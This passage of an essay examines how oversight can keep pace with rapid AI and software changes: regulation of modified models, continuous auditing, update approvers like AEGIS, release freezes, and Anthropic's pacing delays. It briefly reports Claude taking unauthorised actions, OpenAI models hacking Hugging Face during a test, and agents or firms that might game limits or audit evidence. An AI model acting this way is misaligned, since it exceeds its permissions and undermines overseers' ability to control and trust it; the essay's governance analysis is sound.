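None of this has been tested in practice, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring, with an optional template for providers.

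Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment, but if it significantly improves the design in 2028, the full rules apply. The exemption spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old model in place or describe a large change as a small one.

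Freyer and colleagues report that in Europe, the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead medical device makers to sell devices whose models don't change. This keeps the certificate up to date, but data drift can still make a fixed model less accurate.

California has a similar but much lighter rule for the most powerful AI models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. They don't need a certificate or prior approval. The Act doesn't define how much modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide.

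That lets the threshold fit the technology, but it also lets the company that has to write the reports set the threshold. A developer that updates its model every five hours would publish 144 reports a month if it counted every checkpoint, but might publish only a few a year if it counted only models with a new name. Outsiders can at least compare the company's stated rule with its releases, provided they can detect the changes it doesn't announce.

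### Replacing the date with a stream of evidence

A certificate could instead stay valid only as long as fresh evidence keeps arriving. The accounting researchers Groomer and Murthy proposed something like this in 1989. They wanted to build audit modules into a company's database applications to examine transactions as they happened and report suspicious ones to the auditor. At the payment company, such a module could report any refund larger than the original charge. The auditor would learn of it the same day, whereas a sample might reveal it months later or miss it entirely.

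Continuous auditing-based conformity assessment (CABCA), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, applies this approach to AI. Its users break a requirement down into quantities that software can measure, set limits for them, and collect evidence repeatedly. For example, the requirement that a model treat customers fairly might become a limit on how much the share of fraud complaints it misses can differ between two groups. A company can use the results to check itself, or an outside body can base a certificate on them. A failed check could then suspend the certificate until the company fixes the problem.

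What a check measures matters as much as how often it runs. If the payment company measured the difference in average reply time instead, it could run the check every minute and still learn nothing about missed fraud.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, began testing a similar route called 20x in 2025. Its older route relies on long written descriptions of a provider's security controls. Under 20x, the provider uses automated checks to show that it meets security indicators, such as whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in. Independent assessors examine how the checks work, and the government decides whether to authorise the service. If a check fails, the provider has to deal with the problem and can eventually lose its authorisation. Providers can make routine changes without asking permission, but have to announce the largest ones in advance.

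A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015 that engineers keep such arguments up to date while a system is running, and other researchers have since adapted the idea to frontier AI models. They link each claim to measurements, so that software can flag the claim when a measurement crosses its limit.

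The payment company might cite a proof that covers the payout code and a nightly check that finds no excessive refunds as evidence that it never refunds too much. If an agent changed the code and the proof no longer passed, software could mark that part of the argument as unsupported and trace which conclusions depended on it. An engineer would then have to repair the proof, find other evidence or withdraw the claim. Software can update an argument's status in seconds, but a new kind of risk may require a new argument, which takes people longer.

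### A program that approves updates

Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that tests each new version of a medical model on a fixed set of cases, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. AEGIS also checks the version already in use and raises an alarm if that version appears to be at risk. The worst result is a rejection together with an alarm, because the current version may be failing and there is no sound replacement. The hospital would then have to consider working without the model.

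The researchers tested AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The starting model detected 72.3 percent of cases. A later version detected 70.2 percent. This was above the fixed minimum of 66 percent but more than the permitted 1.5 points below the starting model, so AEGIS sent that version to clinicians. After the researchers corrupted a large batch of training data, another version detected 42.8 percent. AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the version in use.

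AEGIS approved a version between those two that detected 69.7 percent. Afdideh and colleagues report that it was above all the thresholds, yet it had fallen further below the starting model than the version that went to clinicians. The patient data had also been altered drastically at that point, and the rules may treat such periods differently. A hospital would still want to know why the larger loss needed less scrutiny, so someone has to review the rules as well as the decisions.

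The researchers staged these faults to produce particular decisions, so the results mainly show that the program follows its rules. They also ran a more realistic test of whether it could detect patients from a different hospital. With batches of 500 patients, it always detected them, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. But this check compares only the inputs, such as vital signs, so it would miss a case where the same vital signs came to indicate a different risk of sepsis. Afdideh and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and its thresholds illustrative.

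### What a stream of evidence leaves out

Automated schemes tend to cover whatever software can measure. An automated check for excessive refunds would miss the yen mistake, as the refund proof did. Software would have even more trouble measuring whether an engineer understands the refund code or would dare to stop a release. Supporters can reply that automation gives auditors more time for such questions, and that a yearly audit by people also misses a great deal. This is a good reply if the auditors use the time that way. A customer who sees a certificate renewed every hour may assume it covers everything, so the certificate should list the requirements that only people have checked, with the date of each check.

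The audited company also produces most of the evidence. It could run the checks on a well-behaved copy of its model, or quietly stop collecting a measurement that has begun to look bad. Traditional auditors depend on company records too. A continuous feed can make tampering harder, because the company has to keep a false story consistent every day. The auditor can help by keeping some test cases secret, comparing the version identifier in the evidence with the one in use, and occasionally sending requests through an ordinary customer account. A missing result should count as a failure. These measures work well only if the auditor can get access without the company's permission.

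A continuous check also needs a starting assessment. AEGIS compares new versions with the first model, so if the first model performed badly for one group of patients, later versions could do the same and pass. Someone also has to judge what could go wrong in order to choose the measurements and limits. Defenders of continuous auditing can accept this, since the stream of evidence is meant to extend the initial examination. But people then have to repeat that examination from time to time, because new uses bring risks that nobody thought to measure at the start.

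### Designs and results

The American change control plans have the most extensive track record, with 43 authorised plans in Dabek and colleagues' count and at least one published update, to Fibresolve. FedRAMP has authorised services through 20x, which shows that its process can produce decisions but not that authorised services suffer fewer break-ins. California requires developers to publish reports, but these don't measure safety either. CABCA and automatically updated safety cases are still mainly designs, with little evidence that they improve outcomes. The EU's rules on substantial modification have no results because they don't apply yet.

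Counting plans doesn't show whether patients are better off. A useful study would follow devices with and without plans, record every update, and compare how accuracy changed. The FDA's database of adverse events can't substitute for such a study. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 events involving 823 AI devices, which found the system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. Hospitals report events such as injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so the database might not show whether updates under a plan were making a device slightly worse each year.

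## When is it better to slow the changes down?

Faster tests, cheaper reviews and plans approved in advance are meant to help oversight keep up without slowing the changes. An organisation can also slow the changes themselves. Doing so has drawbacks every day, whether or not an inspector finds anything, so the organisation needs a reason to expect that waiting will help.

### Limits, freezes and error budgets

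The simplest way to slow changes down is to limit how many each author may have open. Suppose the payment company runs 20 agents and allows each of them two open pull requests. An agent with two waiting can't open a third until an engineer merges or rejects one. At most 40 changes would be open at once. Engineers who clear 40 a day would get through them in about a day, compared with ten days for a backlog of 400. The agents would also start from more recent code, so their changes would conflict less often. There would be fewer pairs of changes that could conflict, too, since 40 open changes form 780 pairs and 400 form 79,800. Agents could get around the limit by putting more into each pull request, so the company would need to limit the size of pull requests as well.

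A *release freeze* stops all releases for a set period, such as the week of a big sale, when a fault would do the most harm. In their 2016 book on running large services, Google's engineers attributed roughly 70 percent of outages to changes in a live system, so a freeze should prevent some outages, but it may only postpone them. If the payment company's agents keep writing changes through a two-week freeze, 840 will be waiting at the end, and if 1 percent are faulty, about eight faulty changes will go live together. Meta reduced its backlog by using a risk score to let more than 10,000 changes through during one freeze.

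An *error budget*, which Google popularised, slows a team only after things have gone wrong. A service that promises to work 99.9 percent of the time allows itself 0.1 percent failures. Over 30 days, that comes to

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

of complete outage. If a bad release takes the service down for half an hour, the team has about 13 minutes left. Once it has used those up, it stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. Google's published example of such a policy exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs.

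Setting the budget in advance avoids an argument that product managers and engineers would otherwise have after every outage, but the budget counts only the failures that monitoring records. The yen mistake would use none of it, even though it affected 0.1 percent of the payment service's requests.

### What open-source maintainers did

Open-source maintainers have less control, because anyone can send them work and many of them review it in their spare time. When AI meant that submissions took almost no effort to write, several projects restricted who could submit what.

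The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15 percent to less than 5 percent in 2025. Maintainers therefore had to read more than three times as many reports to find each real flaw. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, began asking contributors in August 2025 to disclose AI help, and in January 2026 they limited AI-written pull requests to problems they had already agreed to fix. The same month, the drawing-software company tldraw announced that it would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. In February, GitHub gave projects a setting to turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators.

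These rules reduce the number of submissions instead of delaying them, so no backlog builds up. They also turn away some good work. Ghostty's rule probably turns away less of it than tldraw's, since a contributor can still propose a problem and wait for approval. It is hard to say how much any of the rules improved the software, because maintainers never find out what the rejected changes would have done.

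### What Anthropic delayed

AI companies face a similar choice about new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30), he proposed principles for legislation and announced several voluntary steps.

Anthropic made headlines when it delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had earlier paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic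 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

The pretraining delay gives time to the people who protect the weights and design the training, but inspectors can't use it to examine the new model, because the model doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its *misuse classifiers*, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Because these models already exist, evaluators can keep testing them during the pause, but it ends when the filters are good enough, whether or not the evaluators have finished. Another measure comes closer to setting aside time for inspection. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company limited its own staff's use of one frontier model "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring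 and controls".

The last measure is a trial. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This gives inspectors two weeks with a finished model before it can influence its successors. However, the measure's stated aim is to limit how fast AI can speed up AI research, and it does not require anyone to test the model during those days. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out 97 days after the date it covered, so an outside review at that speed would be about one seventh done when the 14 days ended.

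*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a checkpoint's *hash*, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, perhaps ten at first, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The hash would show that the version in use is the one that was tested.

### Two or three days

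The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model's estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

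The 14-day wait has a larger effect if a company repeats it for every new model. The group expects this to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation, it expects delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delays.

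All of these are forecasts about a kind of AI that nobody has built, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the longer ones are. They also estimate only how much later a capability arrives. If Anthropic's engineers spent the six weeks fixing a security gap that could have let someone steal the weights, the estimate of two to three days would be the same. That estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay gives society six more weeks to prepare, but it doesn't measure whether the next model will be safer.

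### What the argument for slowing assumes

Slowing changes down helps oversight only if inspection finds faults that matter. In code, inspection finds a good share of them, as the tests of AI reviewers and of Meta's risk score showed. This is less certain for frontier models, since METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If a test can't detect the problem, running it for more weeks helps little, unless people use the time to build a better test.

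Slowing down also helps only if someone uses the extra time. There is some evidence that Anthropic is doing so. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment projects. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be pausing between models, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to.

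A pause with a condition attached is easier to trust than one with only an end date. Amodei would rather have rules that block a model until its safeguards improve than rules that cap the computing power for AI research, because a blocked company has a reason to do the safety work. Lifland's group prefers the cap for now, and points out that judging whether a model is safe enough will lead to disputes that the current science of risk assessment can't settle. A team that must fix its tests before it may release again will probably fix them, but somebody else has to decide when they are fixed. Anthropic itself makes that decision for the pretraining delay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

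Finally, slowing down is better only if the waiting changes don't pile up into something harder to inspect. The frozen codebase with 840 waiting changes doesn't meet this condition, and a delayed model might not either. annawang decided against blocking the training of new checkpoints partly because methods would keep improving during the block, so the next model would be a bigger jump. Blocking would also give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of research adds about as much as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

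### A fix that couldn't wait

Slowing all changes also slows repairs. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The worse one let an attacker take control of a web server by sending it a specially built request. When a request used too much memory, PHP stopped partway through its work, sometimes leaving incomplete data that an attacker could exploit.

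According to Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026), researchers reported the PHP2Shell flaw on August 27, a developer proposed a fix on September 25, and the team finished it on October 18. Word leaked on October 20, so PHP released the fix the next day, a day ahead of schedule and 55 days after the report. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. Mass activity began shortly after the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

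A company in the middle of a two-week freeze would have been exposed during that period. This is a decisive objection to a freeze with no exceptions, but most freezes and error budgets make an exception for security. annawang's proposal does too, since the auditor could release one named checkpoint early in an emergency to deal with a specific incident. Someone needs to approve each use of the exception, or agents will soon be describing new features as security fixes.

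Even an urgent fix needs inspection. PHP's fix touched 390 files because so much code relied on the old behaviour, and CrowdStrike's unstaged update in 2024 showed that a security company can cause damage by rushing. The risk of waiting also changes with time. Before October 20, few people knew of the flaw, so a careful review was probably worth the delay. Once the fix was public, attackers could study it, and every further day helped them more than reviewers.

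### Rivals who don't wait

A company that slows down may lose to one that doesn't, and if the winner is more careless, the delay could make things worse. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies said "intense competitive pressure" discourages slowing alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make joint pacing possible.

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would therefore use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, which a company could accept once but not for every model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Lifland replies that making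 the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The risk of losing the lead is thus a strong objection to one country slowing down for years, but not to a delay of weeks.

For ordinary software, slowing changes down may hurt a firm's competitiveness less than managers fear. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study wrote more code after adopting agents but finished hardly any more tasks. If much of the extra code never becomes a finished product, customers may notice little difference when a firm limits open changes.

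### Faster inspection instead

If labour is the only shortage, the payment company should buy more reviews at 12 cents a change instead of making changes wait for a person. But some evidence takes time to appear however much a company spends. The payment company needs two weeks to confirm that a complaint was about fraud, and a staged release reveals a fault only after enough customers run into it. Inspection can also be fast and still miss half of the faults. A delay can then give a company time to improve its inspection, as when Anthropic holds back releases until its filters are better.

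### When waiting is worth its price

A rough calculation helps to decide. Waiting is worthwhile if

chance of a fault × chance that waiting reveals it × harm it prevents > cost of the delay

Suppose a change to the payout code has a 1 percent chance of sending $200,000 to the wrong accounts, and a two-day check would catch half of such faults. The check saves $1,000 on average, so it is worth doing if the delay costs less than $500 a day.

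The case for slowing down is stronger when the harm is harder to reverse. If the company could recover 90 percent of the money, the same check would save only $100. The theft of model weights, by contrast, cannot be undone, so it makes sense to improve security before training a model that thieves would want.

The case for slowing down is also stronger when faults take a long time to detect, because a fault that nobody notices keeps doing damage. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board. The company found this out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. There is much less reason to wait when a fault sets off an alarm within minutes, because a rollback can limit the damage.

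A delay is also worthwhile only if the inspectors learn something from it. If two more days of checking the payout code would raise the share of faults caught from 50 to 55 percent, the extra checking would save only another $100. The payment company might therefore hold changes to the payout code for two days, merge corrections to its help pages at once, and install a fix like PHP's within the hour.
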